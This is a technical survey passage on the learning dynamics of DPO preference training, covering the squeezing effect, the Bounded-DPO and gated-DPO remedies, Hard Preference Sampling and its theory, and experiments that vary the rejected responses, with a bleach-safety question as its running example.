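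Ren and Sutherland prove that the token being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. Squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when the rejected token starts out less likely. In a test with 50 classes, they pushed down a class whose probability was about 0.00001. The most likely class gained a lot of probability and all the others lost some, including three that had been fairly likely.

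A nearly impossible rejected token causes so much trouble because the downward push on its logit grows as the token becomes rarer. This push has size $1 - p$, which is 0.999 for "Butter" and 0.300 for "Vinegar". The upward push on a chosen token also has size $1 - p$, so it shrinks as that token becomes more likely. In DPO, only the weight of the pair limits the downward push.

### Random off-policy and on-policy rejected responses

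Whether a random rejected response causes squeezing depends on the pool it is drawn from. An answer to another prompt is very unlikely under the policy, at least at the start. For example, "Heat" is an improbable first word after a question about mould, but "tin" is easy to predict after "Heat the oven to 180 °C and grease the". The strongest squeezing should therefore come in the first few words, where the response is least like what the model would write. Answers written by a different model are a milder case, with unlikely words scattered through them.

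When a model generates its own rejected responses, they consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Lowering the probability of these tokens moves probability from the peaks of the distribution to the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason on-policy training often works better, though they suspect there are others.

The advantage lasts only while the samples are fresh. Over several epochs (passes over the dataset), a vinegar answer that was likely at the start becomes unlikely, and training continues to lower its probability.

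The falling weight limits the damage from easy pairs, but perhaps not enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, argues that the main problem is moderately easy rejected responses, those with $\sigma(m)$ between 0.8 and 0.99. These values correspond to margins between about 1.4 and 4.6 and weights between 0.20 and 0.01. For the easy pair in the first table, the small weights applied between margins 2 and 5 add up to 1.5 times the total applied before margin 2, though over 17 times as many updates.

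### What happens in real training runs

Ren and Sutherland looked for these effects in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 random pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text.

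During DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing while almost every tracked response lost probability. The rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings and then the rephrasings of the chosen response. The chosen response fell slowest. This fits the idea that updating on one response also shifts the probability of similar text in the same direction. The fall of the chosen response while its margin grows is known as likelihood displacement, a term some papers use interchangeably with "squeezing effect".

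To find the missing probability, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that the model's predictions became much more sharply peaked. The most likely tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen response. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, as the theory predicts, because it leaves the model more confident and the rejected responses less likely.

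Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. They tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. Before DPO, the model with the extra fine-tuning was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude.

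The drawback of this remedy for safety training is that it first teaches the model to imitate every rejected answer, including the dangerous ones, and relies on DPO to undo this. Ren and Sutherland expect DPO's gradient to be strong enough, but the comparisons measured which answers the judges preferred overall, not how often the model still gave harmful advice.

### Do the two pushes cancel?

The three-token example leaves out the push on the chosen response. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier work, adds it. When both pushes act in the same context with equal strength, the terms in $p$ cancel and the logits become

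$$z' = z + \eta\,(e_w - e_l).$$

After a step of size 1 with "Nothing" chosen and "Butter" rejected, the probabilities are 0.463 for "Vinegar", 0.537 for "Nothing" and 0.0002 for "Butter". The safe word, "Nothing", now gains probability, and squeezing no longer occurs.

Ren argues that this protection weakens after the first word on which the two responses differ. From there on, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the upward push no longer exactly offsets the downward one. The pushes also accumulate differently over many examples, which Ren sums up as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". The upward pushes spread probability among the many continuations that can be good, while the downward pushes keep moving it to the token that was already most likely.

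One test used a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16. Both the positive and the negative sequences were random, so there was no preference to learn. Training on the positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter, but adding equally strong negative ones made them more peaked. The peaks must therefore come from the training process itself, at least in this small model.

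*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow rapidly in the directions where the loss surface curves most steeply. It proposes modifying the logits using sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that favours flatter regions of that surface.

### Probing positive and negative learning separately

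Tracking log-probabilities can't show which of the two pushes caused a change, since both happen in the same step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate them. They first train a model to the end and collect its answers to prompts that were not in the training data. Then they return to earlier checkpoints and ask whether an update would have made those final answers more likely. The score is the inner product of two gradients,

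$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the final answers. A positive score means that the update moves the model towards them. Gradients add, so the upward and downward parts of the DPO loss each get a score of their own at the same checkpoint. These scores closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

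Wang and colleagues first tested a method for making models forget, which only pushes the probability of answers down. Its scores stayed positive throughout, so pushing answers down can steer a model steadily towards particular alternatives. They then used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on unseen prompts from the same dataset. Here, the upward push accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the downward push had no clear steering effect.

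The next experiment used prompts from Anthropic-HH's helpfulness data. Early in training, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers and the downward push moved it away from them. Later, these effects reversed. A second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed a similar late change in the downward push.

These results limit what anyone can infer from the squeezing effect. If the downward push drove the model towards its most likely answers throughout training, it should have had positive scores at every step. Wang and colleagues accept the analysis of a single step but warn against using it to describe a whole training run. Their method uses the final model's output as the target, so a positive score doesn't mean that the answer is good or safe. The unfamiliar prompts were also about helpfulness, so the results don't show how the two pushes behave on dangerous questions.

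### Changing the loss

One family of remedies leaves the data alone and weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. Bounded-DPO, the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

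The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, however small the policy's own probability becomes. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore reduce the loss by only a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, *Rethinking DPO* proves that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response always keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it can lose at most half. Real training mixes thousands of pairs, and the loss on each goes up and down, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

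The case for the method in *Rethinking DPO* rests partly on the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected probability, which contains $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ and grows without limit. This overstates the danger somewhat. Training changes logits, and the push on each logit stays bounded. What Bounded-DPO does to that push is easier to see by writing the ratio of policy to reference as $\rho_l$. Relative to the push on the chosen response, the one on the rejected response shrinks by the factor

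$$\frac{\lambda \rho_l}{\lambda \rho_l + 1 - \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 when the rejected response's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, and 0.001 when it has fallen to a thousandth.

*Rethinking DPO* reports that Bounded-DPO outperforms existing methods and better balances raising the probability of the chosen response against lowering that of the rejected one. One of those existing methods adds a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. At the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and a coefficient of 1, the added term starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's upward push on that response, and it doesn't weaken as the margin grows. Bounded-DPO avoids this imbalance, but it puts little pressure on the model to make a harmful answer much rarer than a tenth of its original frequency.

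Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use the current probability of the rejected response instead of its change from the reference. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s - \tau\,]\big),$$

where $s$ is either the geometric mean of its token probabilities or their 10th percentile. The threshold $\tau$ sets where the gate begins to close and $\alpha$ how sharply. With the mean, $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, so a response whose tokens average 0.3 gets the full push. At an average of 0.05 the gate is 0.076.

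The gate also delays saturation. In the closed-door example, the log-probability of the rejected response had fallen by 30 and that of the chosen response had risen by 2. Without the gate and with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 3.2 and the pair's weight is 0.039. With the gate at 0.076, the margin inside the loss is only 0.43 and the weight is 0.39, so the push on the chosen response is ten times as strong. The push on the rejected response is 0.39 × 0.076, or 0.030, close to the earlier 0.039. The gate therefore helps here mainly by continuing to raise the chosen response.

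Mouiche and Bahi compared the methods using a model with 410 million parameters and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives average changes in log-probability, and the margins leave out $\beta$. The change for the rejected response is the change for the chosen response minus the margin.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
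| Extra fine-tuning on rejected responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 |
| Gated DPO, mean token probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

With gating, the probability of the chosen response rose slightly instead of falling sharply, and the probability of unrelated responses nearly stopped collapsing. Ren and Sutherland's remedy helped unrelated responses a little but did not help the chosen one. Their positive result came from a larger model and was based on judges' preferences, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Mouiche and Bahi also had judges compare answers, and report that the judges preferred the gated versions across four models and several losses.

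One drawback of gated DPO is its smaller margin. It divided the probability of a typical rejected response by 1,500 to 2,000, while plain DPO divided it by about 280 billion. Gated DPO is also sensitive to its threshold. When the gate was combined with the extra fine-tuning and $\tau$ was lowered to 0.03, the gate barely activated on this model and the chosen response still fell by 5.42. With the 10th percentile and the default settings, the gate never drops below 0.44, so it can't switch off the rejected response completely.

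Zhang and colleagues developed a similar design for models that take images. Their gate uses the average log-probability of the rejected response, and they combine it with gentler fine-tuning and mostly on-policy rejected responses. On a standard image-captioning test, their model scored 142.6, compared with 136.9 for DPO. That gain came from the combined method, though they report that the gate contributed most.

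For harmful responses, these gates have a weakness that tests on captions and general preferences would not reveal. They measure the probability of one exact string. A 40-word warning and a 40-word recipe for chlorine gas can both have tiny probabilities as exact strings, even if the model often gives one kind of advice and almost never gives the other. A gate may therefore close on one answer that recommends vinegar while the model still recommends vinegar in other words.

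## Hard Preference Sampling, a rule that picks hard rejected responses

A developer can change which rejected responses are pushed down without changing the push itself. Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2025, favours rejected responses that a reward model scores almost as highly as the chosen one. They link this rule to a worst-case adversary and argue that it reduces harmful output.

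### The sampling rule

Zou and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of single questions and answers with a focus on safety. Each prompt came with two responses that people had compared. For each prompt, the team generated 100 more with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, and scored them with a separate reward model. The top-ranked response serves as the chosen one, and the others are candidates for rejection. The probability of drawing candidate $y$ is

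$$q_\gamma(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\gamma\, s(x,y')}},$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, the sum runs over all the candidates, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores.

Suppose there are only three candidates for the bleach question, and the reward model takes account of chlorine gas. The scores are invented.

| Rejected candidate | Score | $\gamma = -5$ | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
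|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response plus "such a chore!" | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| "It might be worth asking a professional cleaner." | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| "Vinegar is safe" | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

At $\gamma = 0$, HPS picks at random from the responses ranked below the chosen one. At $\gamma = 5$, it nearly always picks the near miss, and at $\gamma = -5$ the order of likelihood reverses. The dangerous answer is the least likely pick at $\gamma = 5$ because the reward model gives it a low score, so it counts as easy. With a positive $\gamma$, the better the reward model is at detecting danger, the less often HPS trains on dangerous responses.

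The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the scale of the scores and the number of candidates. At $\gamma = 5$, a candidate that scores 0.4 higher than another is $e^{5 \times 0.4}$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be picked. If one candidate scores 0.9 and 98 others score 0.5, the rule picks the hard one in only 7% of draws. If the reward model reported the same scores on a scale ten times as large, the rule would pick that candidate almost every time.

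Zou and colleagues define the method with $\gamma$ above 1, but in their experiments they raise it in steps from −5 to 5 during training. Training therefore favours the lowest-scored responses at first and the hard ones only later. They also use a cosine learning-rate schedule, which usually starts high and falls to nearly zero. If it falls all the way to zero, the second half of training accounts for 18% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last fifth, when $\gamma$ is highest, for little more than 1%. Most of the learning would then happen before the rule starts to favour hard responses. The published comparisons do not include a run with a constant $\gamma$, so they cannot show how much the hard responses contributed.

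Each training step uses one rejected response per prompt, which keeps training time low. Training took 64.4 hours with HPS, 62.8 hours with ordinary pairs, and 168.4 hours with a loss that learns from the full ranking of candidates.

### The case for hard examples

According to Zou and colleagues, a pairwise loss that always rejects the worst candidate does not train the model against other bad responses. They expect that if a model can tell the chosen response from its closest competitor, the remaining candidates will be easier for it to reject.

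They take the idea from contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent images or sentences as vectors. Training pulls together the vectors of two matching examples, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes apart those of non-matching examples, known as negatives. Many methods draw the negatives at random. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, instead favoured negatives that the model currently places close to the example in hand. For an example $x$ with vector $f(x)$, they draw a negative $x^-$ with probability proportional to

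$$e^{\kappa\, f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\, p(x^-),$$

where $p$ is the ordinary data distribution and $\kappa$ sets the hardness (they call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with DPO's $\beta$). HPS keeps the exponential form and puts a reward score in place of the similarity.

On the STL10 image dataset, this sampling raised classification accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over random negatives. It needed 60 epochs to match what random negatives achieved in 400. Robinson and colleagues suspect that part of the speed-up comes from the larger gradients that hard negatives produce. Hard pairs similarly keep a high weight in the DPO loss.

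Later work outside safety supports the idea. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trains sentence vectors to reflect opinions instead of wording. Its method makes hard negatives by rewriting a statement to reverse the opinion while keeping the words similar. It can also make hard positives by changing the words while keeping the opinion. On a test of these hard cases, training with only hard negatives reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for only hard positives and 79.9% for both. On natural text, hard negatives mattered less, and neither kind alone matched the combination.

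*DynamicPO* (2026) studies recommendation systems trained with versions of DPO that use several rejected items per example. With one version and no selection of hard items, recommendations got worse once the number of rejected items passed a certain point, even though the training loss kept falling. *DynamicPO* attributes this to easy items, which together outweigh the few close to the decision boundary.

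*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar argument for mathematical reasoning. A model can reject a random failure by a superficial feature, just as it can reject the oven answer by its topic. A nearly correct solution makes the model learn which step went wrong. For the bleach question, "Vinegar is safe" would teach the model what makes an answer wrong far better than the near miss about chores would.

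### Two theorems about the worst case

The theory behind HPS starts from a loss that compares the chosen response with a whole distribution $p$ of rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)} + N\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}\big]}\right].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $N$ is the number of rejected candidates. When $N = 1$, this is the DPO loss.

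The min-max theorem concerns what happens as $\gamma$ grows without limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, q_\gamma) \;\longrightarrow\; \sup_{p \in \Pi}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, p) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to \infty,$$

where $\Pi$ contains every distribution over responses ranked below the chosen one. In words, sampling ever harder responses should give the same loss as an adversary who picks the worst permitted rejected response for the current policy. Minimising that loss over $\theta$ would then train the policy against the adversary.

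The margin theorem describes the policy that minimises this worst-case loss in the limit of very many candidates:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \Big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \max_{y \,\text{ranked below}\, y_w} \hat r_\theta(x, y) \Big).$$

It maximises the margin between the chosen response and whichever rejected candidate has the highest implicit reward.

The adversary in both theorems can pick only from the ranked candidates. In the experiments, these are the 100 generated responses and the two from the dataset, minus the chosen one. If none of them recommends vinegar, the guarantee doesn't cover that advice, even if the tuned model is likely to give it.

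The min-max theorem has a more basic problem. HPS draws responses by their external score $s$, while the adversary picks the response with the highest implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ under the policy. In an earlier example, the loss was 0.744 for "Vinegar is safe" and 0.668 for the near miss. With the scores above and $N = 1$, raising $\gamma$ moves the HPS loss towards 0.668, because the near miss has the higher external score, but the adversary would pick the vinegar answer. HPS and the adversary agree only if the candidate with the highest external score also has the highest implicit reward, or ties for it.

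The appendix proof ignores this difference. It is meant to show that HPS almost never draws a response whose implicit reward is below a threshold set just under the highest implicit reward. To bound that probability, the proof substitutes the threshold for the external score, as if a response with a low implicit reward must also have a low external score. The converse also fails, since the response in the vinegar example has the highest implicit reward and the lowest external score.

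Robinson and colleagues proved the corresponding result for contrastive learning, where it holds because the same similarity determines both the sampling and the loss. Zou and colleagues could restore the result by sampling according to the policy's own implicit rewards, but they would have to compute those rewards for every candidate and update them during training, which would use up much of the time that HPS saves.

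The proof of the margin theorem makes a smaller error by replacing the logarithm of an average exponential, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^r]$, with the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[r]$. For rewards of 0 and 2 in equal proportions, the first is about 1.43 and the second is 1. The error doesn't affect the result here because the adversary puts all the probability on the top candidate, so both expressions equal that candidate's reward.

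A more important weakness is the claim that the margin is as large as possible for any given prompt. Training averages the loss over prompts, and a model with shared parameters may have to accept a smaller margin on one prompt to get a larger one on another. Suppose a model can have worst-case margins of 9 and −1 on two prompts, or 3 on both. The objective in the margin theorem is the average margin, which is higher for the first option (4 rather than 3) even though one of its margins is negative. The loss that HPS minimises flattens out as margins grow, so it is lower for the second option.

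A third theorem, on sample complexity, bounds the distance between the fitted and ideal parameters. For $m$ prompts with $n$ responses each, the bound is of order $n/\sqrt{m}$ for HPS and $n^2/\sqrt{m}$ for the loss on full rankings, in a norm that depends on the dataset. These are upper limits on the error, so the smaller one doesn't prove that HPS is more accurate. They also don't compare HPS with ordinary DPO on pairs.

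### A possible side effect of the loss

The factor $N$ could enlarge margins even if the rejected responses were the same as in DPO. For a single rejected response, the loss with this factor is $\log(1 + N e^{-m})$ and the weight of the pair is $\sigma(\log N - m)$, where $m$ is the margin. With $N = 99$, the weight starts at 0.99 instead of 0.5. At a margin of 2, the weight is still 0.93, compared with 0.12 in DPO.

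It is unclear whether the factor was active in the experiments. Zou and colleagues also write the loss as an average over candidates in which each term carries its sampling probability. Those probabilities add up to one, so averaging over the $N$ candidates divides by $N$ and cancels the factor. They then put a single sampled response into that formula but don't say which constants remain. If $N$ remains, part of any gain in margin comes from a stronger push and would also appear with random rejected responses.

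### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. Their DPO baseline paired the top response with the lowest-ranked one. No baseline used a random rejected response, so the experiments compare a rule that moves from easy to hard responses with one that always uses the easiest.

The table gives the main results. Its reward column comes from a different reward model than the one used in training, and the margins leave out $\beta$.

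| Training data | Test data | Margin, DPO | Margin, HPS | Reward, DPO | Reward, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 0.349 | 2.723 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.346 | 5.725 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.441 | −5.359 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | −5.053 | −4.816 | 0.437 | 0.438 |

After training on HH-RLHF, the margin under HPS was nearly eight times the margin under DPO on the same dataset and about four times on the other. The reward for generated responses stayed almost the same. With $\beta$ included, the margins in the first row are 0.035 for DPO and 0.272 for HPS. For a pair with the average margin, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins would be 51% under DPO and 57% under HPS.

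Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses more closely on safety, gave very different results. Both methods ended with negative margins on both test sets, so on average the models had moved towards the rejected responses relative to the reference policy. A margin of −5.359 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one fell by a factor of about 210. HPS's margins were only slightly less negative than DPO's, and its reward of 0.407 was almost the same as the 0.406 of the model before preference training. The sign of the margin followed the training data rather than the test data, and Zou and colleagues do not explain why.

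The large gain on HH-RLHF also depends on the settings. At $\beta = 0.25$, the margins were −0.206 for DPO and −0.146 for HPS, and at $\beta = 1$ HPS was slightly worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reported KL divergence from the reference was 11.8 for the HPS policy and 8.5 for the DPO policy. When the team applied HPS to four other preference losses, the margins on HH-RLHF improved each time, but by much less. With SPPO, for example, the margin went from −0.978 to −0.969.

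The HPS margin rose with the number of responses per prompt, from 0.600 with 5 to 0.822 with 20, 1.645 with 50 and 2.723 with 100. DPO's margin rose only from 0.166 to 0.349. Zou and colleagues would expect HPS to benefit because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close competitor. But a larger pool also increases $N$, so if the factor was active, the loss could have produced the same trend.

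Preference judgements favour HPS more clearly. The large language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated the answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity. HPS won 58.7% of comparisons with DPO on HH-RLHF and lost 13.6%, with the rest tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF it won 56.1% and lost 11.2%, even though the reward model had put DPO ahead there. In a study with 30 prompts, half from each dataset, 20 human raters gave HPS an average quality score of 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.82 for DPO and 3.63 for the model without preference training. The study gives one overall score per method, so it doesn't show whether the raters found the HPS answers safer or merely more helpful.

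For the automatic evaluations, Zou and colleagues sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric. This can hide even fairly common failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 30% of the time, and the metric always ranks safe answers above dangerous ones. All five samples would be dangerous for only about one prompt in 400, so almost all the reported responses would be safe.

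No experiment in the paper measured how often the tuned models produce harmful responses. In their abstract, Zou and colleagues say that HPS greatly improves reward margins, "thus reducing harmful content generation". They infer the reduction from the margins, and this inference needs separate evidence that a larger margin means a safer policy.

### When a hard response is a good one

A rejected response that scores just below the best may be just as good. Contrastive learning has the same problem, because a photograph drawn as a negative may show the same kind of object as the example. Robinson and colleagues call these false negatives and point out that the hardest negatives are the most likely to be false. They estimate how much false negatives contribute to the loss and subtract that amount. On STL10, combining this correction with hard sampling worked better than using either alone.

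The correction is approximate, and harder negatives did not always improve the results. When the team made the correction more exact by using true class labels to find matching examples, accuracy rose with hardness until it levelled off. This suggests that false negatives cause more of the harm than hardness does. Earlier work on learning similarity found some negatives too hard to be useful and recommended "semi-hard" ones.

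HPS runs this risk because it treats every response except the top-ranked one as rejected. In an earlier example, the reference policy gave the safe answer about bleach 40% of the time, so a hundred samples would contain about 40 versions of that answer. One becomes the chosen response, and if the reward model works well, the other 39 or so are the highest-scored rejected responses. With a large $\gamma$, training would then lower the probability of good safety advice that differs only slightly from the chosen response.

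Zou and colleagues defend the strict rule on safety grounds because they can't guarantee that the lower-ranked responses are free of harmful content. For prompts with several valid answers, they suggest adding a separate loss term in which the second valid answer is the chosen one. In their formulation, though, the first term still includes that answer among its rejected candidates, and a positive $\gamma$ gives it the most weight because it has the highest score among them. The extension also requires knowing which answers are valid.

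Doubtful labels are common even without a rule that favors hard rejected responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Near-ties and reversed pairs can give the model conflicting training signals. These figures rely on automatic scores, so some of the disagreement may come from the scorer rather than the labels.

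A larger pool of candidates adds another source of error. *Mining or Synthesis?* shows that when a verifier makes mistakes, sampling more solutions increases the share of newly accepted solutions that are wrong. The top response out of 100 may likewise rank first because of a flaw in the reward model, and HPS would then reject better answers.

*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) compares three ways to choose the rejected item for DPO in a recommendation task, using a measure of ranking quality where higher is better. Random items gave 0.0491, and always choosing the item the model rated highest was barely better, at 0.0497. A random draw from the several highest-rated items reached 0.0521. The paper attributes the small gain from the highest-rated item to false negatives, since a user may well like an item she has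 never clicked on. That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. HPS with a moderate $\gamma$ similarly spreads its draws over the top candidates.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) uses a stricter safeguard when it trains a model to choose combinations of strategies that make web content more prominent in AI-written answers. It tests each combination repeatedly and considers only those that do significantly worse than the chosen one, which makes a wrong label unlikely. From these it picks the combination that shares the most strategies with the chosen one as the rejected response, so that the pair is still hard.

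HPS uses the reward score to measure both closeness and quality, so it can't separate them. A rule that selected for similar wording and a much lower score would skip the other good answers about bleach and pick "Vinegar is safe". But it could only pick such a response if the candidates included one, and 100 samples from a model that seldom gives such advice may not.

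## Experiments that change the rejected responses

The most direct way to learn what rejected responses contribute is to keep the prompts and chosen responses fixed, replace the rejected responses, and train the model again. Zou and colleagues had no baseline with random rejected responses, so their results can't show what the rejected responses contributed. Other teams have come closer to changing only the rejected responses, but most measured helpfulness, and only one measured how often the tuned models give harmful answers.

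### Fixed chosen responses and varied rejected ones

Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt they gathered five responses from several models and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and separately on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller conversation dataset.

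The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is adjusted for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Each figure is the average of three training runs. The mean reward scores are for UltraFeedback.

| Chosen | Rejected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Win rate, UltraFeedback (%) | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 (%) |
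|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst rejected responses with high-tier ones lowered performance by 2.9 percentage points, while replacing the best chosen responses with low-tier ones lowered it by 10.7. Per point of reward score, the chosen response mattered about five times as much as the rejected one.

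Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses matter most, and they find no steady trend when only the rejected responses change. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate and the scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following instructions) all rise at every step as the rejected responses get worse. The effect is small, but it favours easy rejected responses over hard ones.

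The comparison in the last three rows of the table is flawed because improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets in which the gap stays nearly constant. With a gap of about 3.5, increasing the mean chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With a gap of about 1.4, increasing it from −6.59 to −3.56 raised the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%.

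Swapping the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones the same widened the gap between them from 1.34 to 4.51, but raised the win rate by only 0.8 points. By comparison, two of the datasets have the same rejected responses but chosen responses that differ by 0.58 in mean score, and their win rates differ by 3.2 points.

Another experiment tested the prediction that DPO with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning on the best responses alone. On Open Assistant 2, they were 19.0% and 18.7%. Compared with DPO using rejected responses from the low, medium or high tier, fine-tuning did slightly better on UltraFeedback and slightly worse on Open Assistant 2.

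One result fits less well with the claim that rejected responses hardly matter. Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the pairs in the dataset that matches the best chosen responses with low-tier rejected ones. For each selected prompt, they sampled eight responses from the fine-tuned model, paired the highest-scoring one with the existing chosen response, and labelled the better-scoring of the two as chosen. The rejected responses in these new pairs are strong, yet the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change of rejected tier produced. Some chosen responses also improved, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the chosen or the rejected responses.

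*RS-DPO* earlier compared two ways to pick the rejected response, always using the highest-scored sample as the chosen one. Rejecting the lowest-scored sample gave consistently better results than rejecting a random one of the rest. Random rejection did not improve on the fine-tuned model on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, and *RS-DPO* suggests that some of the random picks were too good to reject. Pan and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the two rules perform similarly, but that contradicts the results *RS-DPO* reports.

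### When the lowest-scored sample is too low

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the worst of many samples makes a better rejected response than the worst of a few. It used four models: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a version fine-tuned by the team ("base") and one already tuned by its developer ("instruct"). The models answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. With the usual pairing of the highest-scored sample and the lowest, Llama instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

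To find a better rule, they drew 200 samples per prompt and marked seven positions in the distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave 84 tuned models. The next table shows the results when the highest-scored sample is always the chosen response.

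| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

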